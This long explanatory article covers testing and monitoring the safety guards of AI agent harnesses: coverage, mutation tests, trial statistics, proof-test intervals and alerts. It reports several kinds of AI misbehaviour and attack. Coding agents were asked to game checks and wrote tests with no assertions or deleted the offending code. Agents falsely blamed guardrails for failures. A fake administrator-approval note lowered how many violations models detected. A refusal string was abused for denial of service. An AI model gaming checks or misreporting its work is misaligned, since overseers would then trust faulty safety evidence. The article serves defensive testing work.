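Dai and colleagues found several routes to similar powers in 152 of the 157 agent projects they studied. In one, hexstrike-ai, a request could reach the host computer's command line without a login, and the reviewers found no sandbox around it. Dai and colleagues recommend that developers define each control by the action or asset it protects, so that the same limits apply whichever route the agent takes.

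Four routes and six exits make 24 combinations, but a team may not need to test them all. If every route calls the same guard function, the team can test all six exits on one route and then a blocked action on each of the other three, which takes nine tests. If each route has its own copy of the guard, someone could break one copy without affecting the others, so the team needs all 24 tests.

A team also has to decide what counts as testing a restriction. An earlier study, *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026), examined the same number of agent systems and derived 403 things to test, of which 248 were restrictions on who may use which tool. It counts a restriction as tested only if the run contains explicit evidence, such as a rejection by the harness. The absence of a forbidden call is not enough. Given requests written to tempt them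 into forbidden calls, agents violated 23 of the 248 restrictions.

Under their definition, a refusal by the model also counts as evidence. That makes sense for judging the whole system, but if the model refuses, the harness's guard may never run. A team that wants to measure the guard should count only runs in which the forbidden request reached it.

The number of routes may itself be uncertain. Dai and colleagues found 127 projects in which plugins or similar extensions can give the agent new powers, so a list made at release can be out of date as soon as a user installs one. Bhardwaj faces a similar problem in counting the different sequences of steps an agent might take, and borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. It relies on how many species they have seen only once or twice:

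estimated total = number seen + (number seen once)² ÷ (2 × number seen twice)

Suppose a team's logs contain 12 routes to a protected action, of which four appear once and two appear twice. The estimated total is 12 + 4² ÷ (2 × 2), or 16, so about four routes are probably missing from the list. The estimate is rough because a route that only an attacker would use may not appear in ordinary logs.

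Dai and colleagues recommend that each risky route have a test that fails when someone removes the safeguard. This is mutation testing with one carefully chosen fault per route. A developer can do it by hand by removing the guard, running the tests, confirming that at least one fails, and putting the guard back. The researchers also want teams to write down what could trigger the danger, what needs protecting, which control should stop it, and which test would fail if the control were missing.

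The person in charge of the project in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* had a rule: "I don't trust a test just because it passes." The project deliberately recreated particular failures and confirmed that the corresponding checks failed. Each recreated failure gives a yes-or-no result, so this is probably the most useful of these measures for a small team.

### How many clean runs are enough?

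A single successful trial with a live model shows very little. A team can repeat the trial, but it needs to know how to interpret a run of successes.

If an agent fails each trial with probability p, the chance that it passes all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a team that sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

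After 300 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. An agent that failed 1% of the time would have only a 4.9% chance of passing all 300. After 30 clean trials, the limit is 10%, which is little reassurance about an agent that can delete files. A team would need 30,000 clean trials to support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 300 trials would cost $1,500 to $4,500 and 30,000 would cost at least $150,000.

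The 3/n rule applies only when there are no failures. With one failure in 300 trials, the limit rises to about 1.6%. A team can't repeat the 300 trials until it gets a clean set and then report only that set. If it fixes the fault behind a failure, it needs new cases, because success on the old ones may show only that the fix works for those cases.

When some failures are acceptable, Bhardwaj recommends three possible results: pass, fail and inconclusive. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 45 of 50 trials. Its observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. If the agent still succeeds 90% of the time after 200 trials, the lower end of the range is just above 85%, and the agent passes.

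These limits hold only for the kind of case in the trials. Repeating one request 300 times measures the failure rate for that request only. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asked language models to identify instructions that broke a policy, then added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. The note raised the share of violations missed by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models in this comparison. Even if 300 trials without such a note produced no failures, they would not measure the failure rate when an attacker adds one.

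A guard can also change what the agent does next, so replaying stored conversations may give the wrong failure rate. Ray ran 389 tasks that contained an attack, both with and without a guard. The attack succeeded only without the guard in 34 tasks and only with it in 5. A blocked agent may try something else that turns out worse, although ordinary variation between runs may explain some of those 5 cases.

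### Well-tested code and wrong verdicts

Testing the harness doesn't improve the classifier's judgement. A harness that passes tests of every exit, condition and route would still run any overstep the classifier misses. In Anthropic's evaluation, its auto-mode classifier missed 17% of real oversteps. With only 52 cases, the true rate for such cases could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

The more dangerous actions an agent attempts, the more likely a classifier is to miss at least one. If the classifier misses a share m of dangerous actions, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ, a formula that Ray uses for guards of this kind. With a 17% miss rate, that chance is 53% for four attempts. The formula assumes that the classifier's errors are independent. If it tends to repeat the same mistake, fewer sessions will contain a miss, but those that do will contain more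 of them.

Making the classifier stricter can cause it to block many permitted requests. Ray tried to adjust 23 models to miss no more than 5% of violations, and all of them ended up blocking everything. With a limit of 10%, Google's Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted requests. These weren't classifiers from finished products, and Ray had only 35 violations to adjust them with, so a company with more data could probably do better.

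An evaluation that grades only the final outcome can miss a safety checker's wrong verdicts. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a model that checks an airline agent's actions against company policy. In one task, the checker approved using a gift card to pay a $192 fare difference, based on the agent's incorrect claim that the card had a $200 balance. The booking system rejected the payment because the balance was too low. Since the rejected payment changed nothing, the agent got full marks in all four trials despite the checker's error.

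The same checker once blocked a valid request because the customer had confirmed it with a full sentence instead of the word "yes". A team should therefore record each verdict and grade it separately from the task's outcome.

### Does coverage predict whether tests find faults?

Inozemtseva and Holmes studied whether tests with higher coverage detect more faults. They took five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines and made 31,000 sets of tests by picking the developers' own tests at random. They then compared each set's coverage with the share of inserted faults it detected. Among sets with the same number of tests, the correlation was low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage, including one very similar to MC/DC, were no better at predicting fault detection. The researchers concluded that coverage can help to find badly tested parts of a program but shouldn't be a target.

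Other researchers disputed how widely this result applies. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015) points out that the same study found a strong relation between coverage and mutation score when it didn't control for the number of tests. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) compared many open-source projects, each with its own complete set of tests, and found that statement coverage was the best predictor of how many inserted faults the tests caught. This comparison is closer to the situation of most developers, who have one set of tests and want to know whether it is any good.

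Researchers from both sides of the dispute, including Holmes, later wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* together (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They argue that studies shouldn't hold the number of tests fixed. A developer who wants to cover more branches normally has to write more tests, so comparing only sets of equal size removes much of the benefit that the study is trying to measure. In their data on 231 real faults, sets of tests with higher coverage were more likely to detect the fault.

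Researchers also dispute how well mutation scores predict fault detection. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) studied 357 real faults and found that mutation scores predicted their detection better than statement coverage did. The relation remained after controlling for coverage. But according to Chen and colleagues, a 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues found only a weak relation once it held the number of tests fixed. Inozemtseva and Holmes had raised the same objection to coverage.

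The later work is more convincing, but the objection still limits what high coverage can show. A test can't detect a fault in code it never runs, so 45% coverage of safety branches is good evidence of a gap, but full coverage is much weaker evidence that the code is safe. In the ten agents that Xiong and colleagues studied, about 26% of the inserted faults went undetected in code that the tests ran and that a coverage report would have counted as tested.

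Most of the evidence in the dispute over coverage comes from studies of Java programs, not of agents or their guards. It is still unknown whether higher coverage of an agent's safety code leads to fewer failures in use.

### How to cheat

A team under pressure to reach a target can raise coverage without testing anything, for example by calling the guard and asserting nothing about the result. Coding agents can also do this. *Bounded Loops* (2026) gave five agents the stated purposes of various automatic checks, but not the checks' code, and asked for changes that met the letter of each requirement while defeating its purpose. To get past a check that every module had a test, the agents wrote tests that contained no assertion, used a different module or tested an unrelated calculation. In several other tasks, they deleted the offending item instead of repairing it.

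Deleting untested safety code also raises safety coverage. In the harness with 200 safety branches, of which the tests cover 90, removing 100 untested branches raises coverage from 45% to 90% but makes the agent less safe. Removing the tags from those branches raises the figure by the same amount without changing the program. Reporting the counts makes either change easy to spot, because a drop from 200 safety branches to 100 should prompt someone to ask why. A team could also require a second person to approve the removal of any guard or tag.

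Route coverage rises if a developer leaves an untested route off the list, and a mutation score rises if someone adds faults that are easy to catch. For example, adding ten more variants of the deleted check would raise the score of the three tests of the guarded tool call from 40% to 80% (12 of 15 faults), but a timeout would still go untested. The team can prevent this by agreeing on the list of faults before anyone writes the tests.

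Sometimes the figures are wrong without anyone cheating. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes a report that calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result, so missing checks were not counted. If 10 of a team's 50 safety tests never start and the other 40 pass, such a report shows a pass rate of 100%. The paper also describes another audit that stopped running without raising an alarm. The team should compare the number of results with the number it expected and treat every missing result as a failure.

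## How can safety code be tested better before release?

Once a team knows which exits lack tests, it has to create the situations that lead to them. A live classifier won't time out or return nonsense on request, but a mock will. This test checks the exit for a failed classifier in the guarded tool call:

```
test "a classifier timeout stops the action":
    classifier = fake that raises a timeout
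    run = fake that counts its calls
    result = guarded_call(delete_file)
    assert run.calls == 0
    assert result == stop("no verdict")
```

The developer can change the first line to produce an empty reply, a misspelt verdict or a lost connection. The first assertion matters more than the second, because a faulty harness could run the action and then report that the action had been stopped.

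### Scripted models and reusable helpers

The same method works for a whole agent. Kohl and colleagues at BMW and Amazon Web Services replace the language model with a mock that returns prepared text or tool requests. The harness records a trace, a log of every step in the run, and the test checks the trace instead of the agent's wording. In one test of an agent that helps drivers, the mock supplies the first part of a conversation about a car's condition. The real model then takes over, and the test checks that it books the right appointment for winter tyres.

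A safety test could use the same switch. The mock could run the agent until a person denies a request, and the real model could then choose the next step. The trace would show whether the agent tried to get the same result another way.

Kohl and colleagues print two tests, both of which check that the agent called the right tools, but a test of a guard usually has to check that a tool did not run. Their tests of the driver agent reached 96% coverage, but the code they measured has only 136 statements. They acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative, since they didn't compare teams with and without these methods. Without changes, their software works only with Amazon's interface to language models.

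Larger harnesses are harder to test this way because a prepared reply passes through several components before it reaches a guard. Each component may require certain fields, stored data or earlier steps. Xiong and colleagues call these requirements "contracts" and think they help explain why tests reach so much more of Kimi Code than of OpenClaw.

Kimi Code's developers wrote helpers that many tests share. Some build a model reply with all the required fields, such as a tool request or the end of a turn. Fake models play back valid sequences of replies, and small local servers imitate the connection to the model provider. To test another reply, a developer can change one part and leave the rest to the helpers.

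OpenClaw's tests also contain many mocks, but the mocks are less organised. A single prepared reply may be enough to test the normal path, but to reach an error handler deep in the program, a developer has to find out what every component along the way expects and set it up, then repeat much of this work for the next case.

This explanation comes from reading the tests of two projects, one of which has five times as much code as the other. Roo Code is a closer match for Kimi Code, since both are written in TypeScript, are about the same size and have a similar number of tests (549 for Roo Code and 595 for Kimi Code). Yet Roo Code's tests reach 68% of the LLM-dependent lines and Kimi Code's reach 93%, so the number of tests doesn't explain the difference. The helpers may well explain it, but Xiong and colleagues don't describe how Roo Code's developers build their tests.

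### Generating tests for a harness

Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, a program that uses a language model to write the missing tests. It works in a loop:

1. It finds LLM-dependent code that the existing tests don't reach.
2. It gives the language model one piece of this code as a target, with general rules for building a valid test. For example, the model should keep the real format of a tool request, recreate any earlier steps that the code relies on, and put each mock where the program will actually use it.
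3. The model asks for the definitions it needs. If the target expects an "Action" object, the model names the object and its file, and an ordinary search program returns the definition. The model then doesn't have to guess which fields an action has.
4. The model writes a test, HarnessTester runs it, and the model revises it in light of the result.

The researchers used GPT-5-mini, an inexpensive model, and allowed two hours per project. On average, the new tests raised line coverage of LLM-dependent code by 25.84 percentage points and branch coverage by 25.41. This would bring the ten agents' average coverage to about 70% of lines and 67% of branches. The best competing tool for each agent raised line coverage by about 15 points and branch coverage by about 14.

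Knowledge of the interfaces made a large difference. Without the rules and the search for definitions, HarnessTester gained only about 13 points on each measure. The full version also improved the testing of decisions about the agent's next step, which developers had tested worst. The share of these decisions with every outcome tested rose from 14% to 42%.

The gains were uneven, though. In OpenClaw, the largest of the ten projects, the new tests caught only 185 more of the 46,967 inserted faults. Two hours is a short time for a project of that size.

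Finding real bugs is a harder challenge than covering code. The researchers collected 250 bugs that the agents' developers had fixed and that the tests at the time had missed. They told each tool which function or class contained the bug, but not what was wrong with it. They counted a bug as found if a generated test failed on the old version and passed on the repaired one, and a person then confirmed that the test had exposed the same bug.

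| Tool | Bugs found, of 250 | False alarms | Total model cost | Cost per bug found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessTester | 43 | 7 | $77.58 | $1.80 |
| HarnessTester without knowledge of interfaces | 15 | 5 | $64.92 | $4.33 |
| Best general-purpose tools | 2 | 0 | $21.68 | $10.84 |

HarnessTester missed the other 207 bugs, 83% of the total, although it was given the locations to check. A clean result from such a tool is therefore weak evidence that a function is correct.

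Developers would also see more false alarms than the table suggests. The experiment didn't count bad tests that failed on both versions of the program, but a developer who has only the current version would need to investigate them. The costs don't include the time people spend investigating.

The researchers then looked for unknown bugs in the latest versions of the agents. They chose 100 functions in each codebase and inspected every test failure by hand. They found 122 real bugs, 34 already known and 88 new. Developers confirmed 69 of the new ones. Another 11 were in Roo Code, whose repository no longer accepted reports. Using the language model cost $81.64 for the whole search.

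Xiong and colleagues don't report how many of these bugs were in safety code. One of the bugs received a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

### A secret in an inner list

The bug that left secrets in Browser Use's saved history was one of the 88. This is a simplified version of the function that handled lists:

```
function redact_list(items):
    for each item in items:
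        if item is text:              replace any secret with its label
        else if item is a dictionary: redact each of its values
        else:                         leave the item unchanged
```

An inner list is neither text nor a dictionary, so the code takes the last branch. This could happen when an action fills in a table, because programs often store a table as a list of rows, each of which is a list of cells.

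HarnessTester's test defines an action of this kind and puts the made-up secret "token-123" in one cell. It builds a valid history around the action, saves it and reads the file. It then asserts that "token-123" is absent and that the label is present. The first assertion failed. The second is still useful after the repair, because a program that saved an empty file would pass the first.

The developers fixed the bug by making the redaction recursive, so it now follows lists inside lists to any depth.

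Full branch coverage of this function wouldn't have exposed the bug, because a list that contains a number also takes the last branch, and leaving a number unchanged is correct. The test needed an input with an unusual shape and had to check the saved file. The best general-purpose tool for Python missed the bug, as did HarnessTester when it ran without information about interfaces. A developer who writes such tests by hand could put the same secret in every kind of structure an action can contain.

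### Tests for exceptions

HarnessTester targets code that depends on a model's output, so it may overlook the code that handles a classifier that never responds. Other tools start from the exceptions in a program. *exLong* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one for Java. The developer chooses a throw statement, and exLong collects the calls that lead to it, the conditions that must hold to reach it, and existing tests of the same code. A language model trained on tests of exceptions then writes a new test.

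The researchers tried exLong on 434 cases in which developers had already written a test to trigger a particular throw statement. Its tests triggered the right statement in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-3.5. With up to five attempts per case, exLong reached 71%. Across whole projects, it triggered only 29% of 649 throw statements, but two older tools that don't use language models triggered 21% and 19%. The researchers offered 35 of the tests to seven projects. Four projects accepted a total of 23 tests, and the other three had not yet decided.

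Those models are now old, but the method may still help newer ones. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 56% to 65% when the researchers gave it the calls and conditions that exLong collects. *A Tool for Generating Exceptional Behavior Tests With Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later version that is easier to use and can run with 75% less memory.

exLong has several drawbacks for agents. It handles only Java, while the ten agents that Xiong and colleagues studied use Python and TypeScript. It needs existing tests that reach the method. It also ignores exceptions from outside libraries, and a classifier timeout will often come from a networking library. Moreover, triggering an exception doesn't show that the code that catches it works. The approach better suits a guard that raises an exception when it detects a forbidden action.

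Some of the same researchers have since reversed the process. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with tests that expect exceptions and have a language model write the missing checks and handlers. They call their tool "effective, though imperfect". The tool could suit a team that writes its safety rules as tests first, but the generated code only has to handle the cases the team thought to test.

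### Behaviour that varies between runs

If a supplier updates the classifier and the new version misses more dangerous actions, the team has to run the real model many times to detect the change. A test with a scripted verdict can't detect it.

Checking whether an agent's success rate has dropped can be expensive. Bhardwaj calculates that a team needs about 100 runs of each scenario to detect a drop of ten percentage points. At $5 to $15 per run, one check with 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

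AgentAssay, his testing framework, reduces this cost in several ways. One is sequential testing, in which the team checks the evidence after each run and stops once it is strong enough. This cut the number of runs by 78% in his experiments. Another is a behavioural fingerprint, a set of numbers describing how the agent worked, including its use of tools. Fingerprints had an 86% chance of detecting changes that a count of passes and failures had no chance of detecting. AgentAssay can also run some checks on recordings of earlier runs, which requires no new model calls.

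An agent's fingerprint can change without the agent getting worse: one that started asking for approval more often would have a different fingerprint and might be safer. Recordings are little help with rare failures, because they contain only what has already happened.

Bhardwaj's experiments covered five models and three scenarios in 7,605 runs, which cost $227 in total, or about three cents each. The tasks were much simpler than those in the $5 to $15 runs that make testing expensive, so the savings on complex agents could be quite different.

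### Do coding agents close the gap?

Developers increasingly have coding agents write both the code and its tests. Agents could fill many of the gaps in safety tests because they can write the error-handler tests that people find tedious. But they could also produce new code faster than anyone tests it.

*An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that agents made in popular repositories. The share that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Much of the rise came from OpenAI's Codex, which made about 69% of July's pull requests. The share of Codex's pull requests that included test changes rose from 31% in May to 58% in July, while the share for another agent, Devin, stayed at around a third. The study didn't measure what the tests covered.

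Agents also compare well with people in how often their pull requests change tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 pull requests involving agents with 95,759 that showed no sign of an agent, from the same 391 Java repositories. For changes of similar size within one repository, the odds that a pull request changed tests were 1.65 times as high if an agent took part. For example, if people changed tests in 60% of their pull requests, the corresponding figure for those involving agents would be about 71%.

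Pull requests with agents added tests more often, but the extra tests made no measurable difference to how much of the new code was tested. The researchers could check this in only 95 repositories. Pull requests with agents also modified or deleted old tests less often, which could be a problem when a team changes a safety rule. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark study in which agents were good at repairing tests that failed, but did worst with tests that still passed but didn't check the new behaviour.

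*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on error paths. The researchers examined 4,882 pull requests by five agents, and half of those that changed the program left its tests unchanged. They then ran the tests for 1,877 merged pull requests and checked which of the agents' new lines the tests reached.

| Kind of line the agent added | Java: share that no test ran | Python: share that no test ran |
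|---|---|---|
| "If" conditions | 13% of 308 | 63% of 3,094 |
| Assignments | 16% of 671 | 63% of 9,472 |
| Throw statements | 68% of 80 | 82% of 536 |
| Try and catch | 86% of 43 | 81% of 1,356 |

Tests missed most of the error handling in both Java and Python. The Java figure for try and catch is imprecise because it comes from only 43 lines in a few fairly small projects. In Python, tests also missed most of the ordinary code, and the gap between error handling and ordinary code is narrower than in Java.

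Agents often wrote tests that did not raise coverage of their new code. The added tests raised coverage of the new lines in only 22.5% of the Python pull requests that had them. In Java, the share was 35.9%, but older tests already fully covered many of the remaining changes.

The study didn't compare agents with people, so it doesn't show that agents test error handling worse. In the mature Java libraries that Lima and colleagues studied, tests also ran fewer than half of the instructions in catch blocks. Agents seem to have inherited an old weakness, but they write so much code that the number of untested handlers may be growing quickly even if the percentage isn't.

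Agents write some tests only to help themselves fix a bug. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied such tests from six models released in 2025 or earlier. The test files contained more statements that printed a value than assertions that checked one. Checks for an expected exception, a range or an approximate value together made up only 3.5% to 9.2% of the assertions.

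Asking for more tests didn't make the agents more successful. GPT-5.2 solved 359 of 500 problems with or without an instruction to write a test. But the benchmark graded each repair with tests that already existed, so this result doesn't show whether the new tests would catch a later mistake, which is the main reason to keep a safety test.

Mocks are another risk. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) analysed 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 and found that agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks to tests. Many mocks are useful, as Kimi Code's tests show, but a reviewer should check that a test of a permission rule doesn't replace the rule with a mock.

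### Tests that preserve a bug

A generated test can be worse than no test if it treats a mistake as correct behaviour. Most test generators look at the code and keep only the tests that pass. If the code wrongly lets an action run after a timeout, a generator may write a test that requires the action to run.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They inserted faults into 145 past changes to three Python projects and kept the faults that the projects' own tests had missed. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, write tests for the changed code without seeing the correct version.

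| What the generated test did | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required the fault (passed only on the faulty code) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Revealed the fault (passed only on the correct code) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passed on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Failed on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test asserted that it should. A guard with its verdict reversed could get the same kind of test. Between 37% and 57% of the tests that required a fault to pass expected an exception, so they could easily be mistaken for careful tests of error handling.

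The researchers followed these tests through later changes to the projects, and at the end 83% to 91% still passed only if the code contained the fault. A developer who corrected the fault would see a test fail and might conclude that the correction was wrong.

The percentages apply only to code that contains a fault the existing tests miss. If the code is right, a test that records its behaviour is useful. The faults were also artificial, and a stronger model might detect more of them. But the code alone often doesn't show what the developer intended. A team can reduce the risk by also giving the model the safety rule and having a person decide the expected result for each case. It should also examine failing generated tests before discarding them, which is how Xiong and colleagues found their 88 new bugs.

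### The first tests for the guarded tool call

The guarded tool call needs only a few tests, and only the last one below needs a live model. The list starts with mistakes that could let a forbidden action run unnoticed. Tests 1 to 5 should all assert that the action didn't run.

1. Have the fake classifier return "block". If the action runs anyway, the guard is useless.
2. Make the classifier time out, then repeat the test with a different error, such as a lost connection.
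3. Return replies that the harness can't interpret, including an empty reply, a misspelt verdict, a reply that breaks off halfway, and "I can't allow this", which contains the word "allow". In the pseudocode, the line that parses the reply is outside the error handler. A reply that crashes the parser would therefore leave the function by none of its six exits, and what happened next would depend on the code that called it.
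4. Return "ask" and let the five minutes run out on a fake clock. Then send a late "yes" and check that it has no effect.
5. Return "ask" and have the person answer "no".
6. Return "ask", have the person answer "yes", and check that the action runs exactly once, with the same details that the person saw.
7. Return "allow" and check that the action runs exactly once. Users would soon notice if this didn't work, but without tests 6 and 7 a guard that stopped everything would pass.
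8. Send one harmless action and one plainly forbidden action to the real classifier, with the settings that the team is about to release. This can catch a misspelt model name.

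## How can safety paths be tested in a running system?

A guardrail that passes every test before release can stop working afterwards, even if nobody edits its code. A supplier may replace the model behind its classifier, an administrator may widen a permission, or a team may send a new kind of traffic by a route that skips the check. Users are unlikely to report the failure, because a broken guardrail looks the same to them as a working one that has nothing to block.

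Anthropic found such a gap in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there was no record of flagged messages to review.

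Anthropic later had a model search everything these people had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also concluded that it was now more likely to have similar gaps it didn't know about. The blog commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company on another gap, in which filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data had not worked for several model generations "without anyone noticing".

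These filters were not part of an agent's harness, but a setting can disable a harness's guardrail in the same way. The biology classifiers may well have passed every test before release, because the problem was which traffic reached them.

### How often to test

Industrial engineers have long had this problem. A valve that must close when the pressure gets too high may sit unused for years, and it can jam without anyone noticing. Engineers therefore operate such equipment on a schedule, which they call proof testing. IEC 61508 covers the practice for electrically based safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers it for the process industry, which includes chemical plants. For a protection that is rarely needed, engineers calculate the average probability that it will fail when called on. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) explains that this is the protection's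 mean unavailability, or the average share of time that it is unable to work.

A simple version of the calculation makes three assumptions. Hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, a test at regular intervals of length T finds every failure, and the team repairs each failure as soon as a test finds it. At time t after a test, the probability that the protection has already failed is 1 − e⁻ᵏ, where k = λt. When k is small, this is close to λt. The probability therefore rises in nearly a straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, and its average is half the final value:

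average share of time dead ≈ λT ÷ 2

Suppose a guardrail has one hidden failure a year. With monthly tests, T is 1/12 of a year and the guardrail is not working about 4.2% of the time, or 15 days a year. Daily tests cut this to about 0.14% of the time, or 12 hours a year. If the company's agents attempt 100 dangerous actions a day, about 1,500 go unchecked each year with monthly tests and about 50 with daily tests.

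A team can also set a reliability target and calculate how often to test to meet it. According to Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, IEC 61511 requires companies to calculate how often to run proof tests. To keep the same guardrail from being dead more than 0.1% of the time, a team would have to test it about every 17 hours.

IEC 61508 sorts protections into four safety integrity levels. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the lowest level a range of 1% to 10%, so 4.2% falls in that level and 0.14% falls in the next. A software team can't use this formula to claim either level, because it is for random hardware failures, and guardrails mostly fail because somebody changed something.

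The constant rate is doubtful for the same reason. *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) calls it a useful approximation for hardware. Software failures probably cluster around releases, new settings and supplier updates, so a team should test after every change it knows about and use scheduled tests to catch failures from changes it doesn't. The team also has to estimate λ from its own records.

The assumption that tests are perfect matters even more. exida's *How to calculate proof test coverage* notes that a real proof test is unlikely to detect every failure. The table compares perfect tests with tests that find 80% of failures and leave the rest hidden until a thorough yearly review. Both columns assume one failure a year.

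| Time between tests | Share of time dead if tests find every failure | Share of time dead if tests find four in five |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 4.2% | about 13% |
| One week | 1.0% | about 11% |
| One day | 0.14% | about 10% |
| One hour | 0.006% | about 10% |

Daily tests that miss a fifth of failures are worse than monthly tests that miss none, and running the daily tests more often hardly helps. A team with such daily tests should first extend them to cover more kinds of failure.

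Slow repairs have a similar effect. If each repair takes a week, the guardrail is down for another 1.9% of the year, far more than the 0.14% of downtime that remains with daily testing. The team at least knows about the failure during that week and can disable the agent's riskier tools until the guardrail works again.

### Test requests that the guardrail must block

The closest thing to a proof test for an agent is a harmless request that the guardrail must block. A scheduled program might send the harness a tool request to delete a dummy file in a protected test folder, then check that the file is still there. The request should bypass the model, because the guardrail isn't tested if the model refuses first.

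*Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) shows why the test should check the action as well as the detector. In NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding guardrails to applications, a detector found forbidden text and returned a positive result, but the surrounding code never passed this result to the part that decides whether to block, so the text went out. Someone checking only the detector would have thought the guardrail was working.

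Liao reproduced 18 faults of this general kind, from 11 groups of projects, by running the same harmless test on the code before and after a repair. Fourteen of them affected enforcement, such as blocking text or interrupting a tool call. For five faults, he compared his tests with ordinary functional tests, and the ordinary tests passed despite the fault. He chose cases he could reproduce reliably, so the study doesn't show how common these faults are. It also doesn't show that any of the guardrails once worked and later broke.

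Where the forbidden content appears also matters. If a filter reads messages but not attachments, a test with forbidden text in both will pass because the filter blocks the message. Liao therefore puts the text only in the part he wants to test. The route a test takes matters for the same reason. A test through Anthropic's ordinary service could have passed every day while the contractors' traffic went unfiltered. A test from a contractor's account would have exposed the gap on the first day.

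Test requests of this kind detect a guardrail that is off, disconnected or badly configured on the route they use. They are of little use for checking whether the classifier still recognises subtler dangers. They can also cause harm, because the action will run if the guardrail isn't working. The target should therefore be something nobody needs, such as an empty file or an inbox the team owns.

Attackers can also exploit a fixed, public test request. In 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a harmless string of characters that always triggered a refusal, so they could test how their applications responded. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains that an attacker could put the string in a document or support ticket that an application would later pass to the model. If the application kept the string in its conversation history, every later request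 would fail too. The string had stopped working by May 2026. A team can avoid this problem by using a new secret marker for each test and accepting it only from a test account.

A protection that is needed only occasionally is better tested just before each use than on a fixed schedule. During some of its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic told its model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. The earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic now requires outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify isolation before every evaluation. A simple check is to try to open an outside address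 from inside the sandbox and confirm that the connection fails.

### Alerts when guardrails go quiet

A team can also monitor how often its guardrails deny actions. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, the reviewing model denied seven. If a team has 10,000 such actions a day and denials occur independently, a day without any denial should happen by chance only about once in three years, so an alert after one such day would rarely be a false alarm. A team with 1,000 actions a day would see no denials on half of all days, and would need ten days in a row without one for equally strong evidence.

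Counting screenings is faster, because the reviewer in the snapshot judged 720 of the 10,000 actions. Even the smaller team would expect about 72 screenings a day, so several working hours without one would be suspicious. But a team needs both counts, because this one would have looked normal in the NeMo case, where the detector ran but its result was not used.

Monitoring should also count the guardrail's verdicts separately for each route and compare them with a record that the guardrail doesn't control. In Anthropic's case, the flag that disabled the classifiers also disabled their logs, and blocks on other traffic could have kept the company-wide total looking normal. A better alert compares the tools' own logs of their actions with the list of verdicts and fires if even one action that needed a verdict ran without one.

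Ordinary monitoring can overlook refusals because it usually counts errors. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so developers need to track refusals separately. Counting refusals from the agent's own words is less reliable, because if an agent falsely blames a safety rule for a failure, the count will include a block that never happened. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) describes an experiment to check whether agents do this. The experiment sends 30 harmless requests to agents whose tools return empty or incomplete results without an error.

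Alerts pose little direct risk to users, though the logs may contain private information. Alerts are poor at detecting partial failures. If a guardrail that normally blocks seven actions a day loses half its rules, it may block three or four, as it also does on many ordinary days. Alerts also help little with a guardrail that should act once a year.

### Breaking the check on purpose

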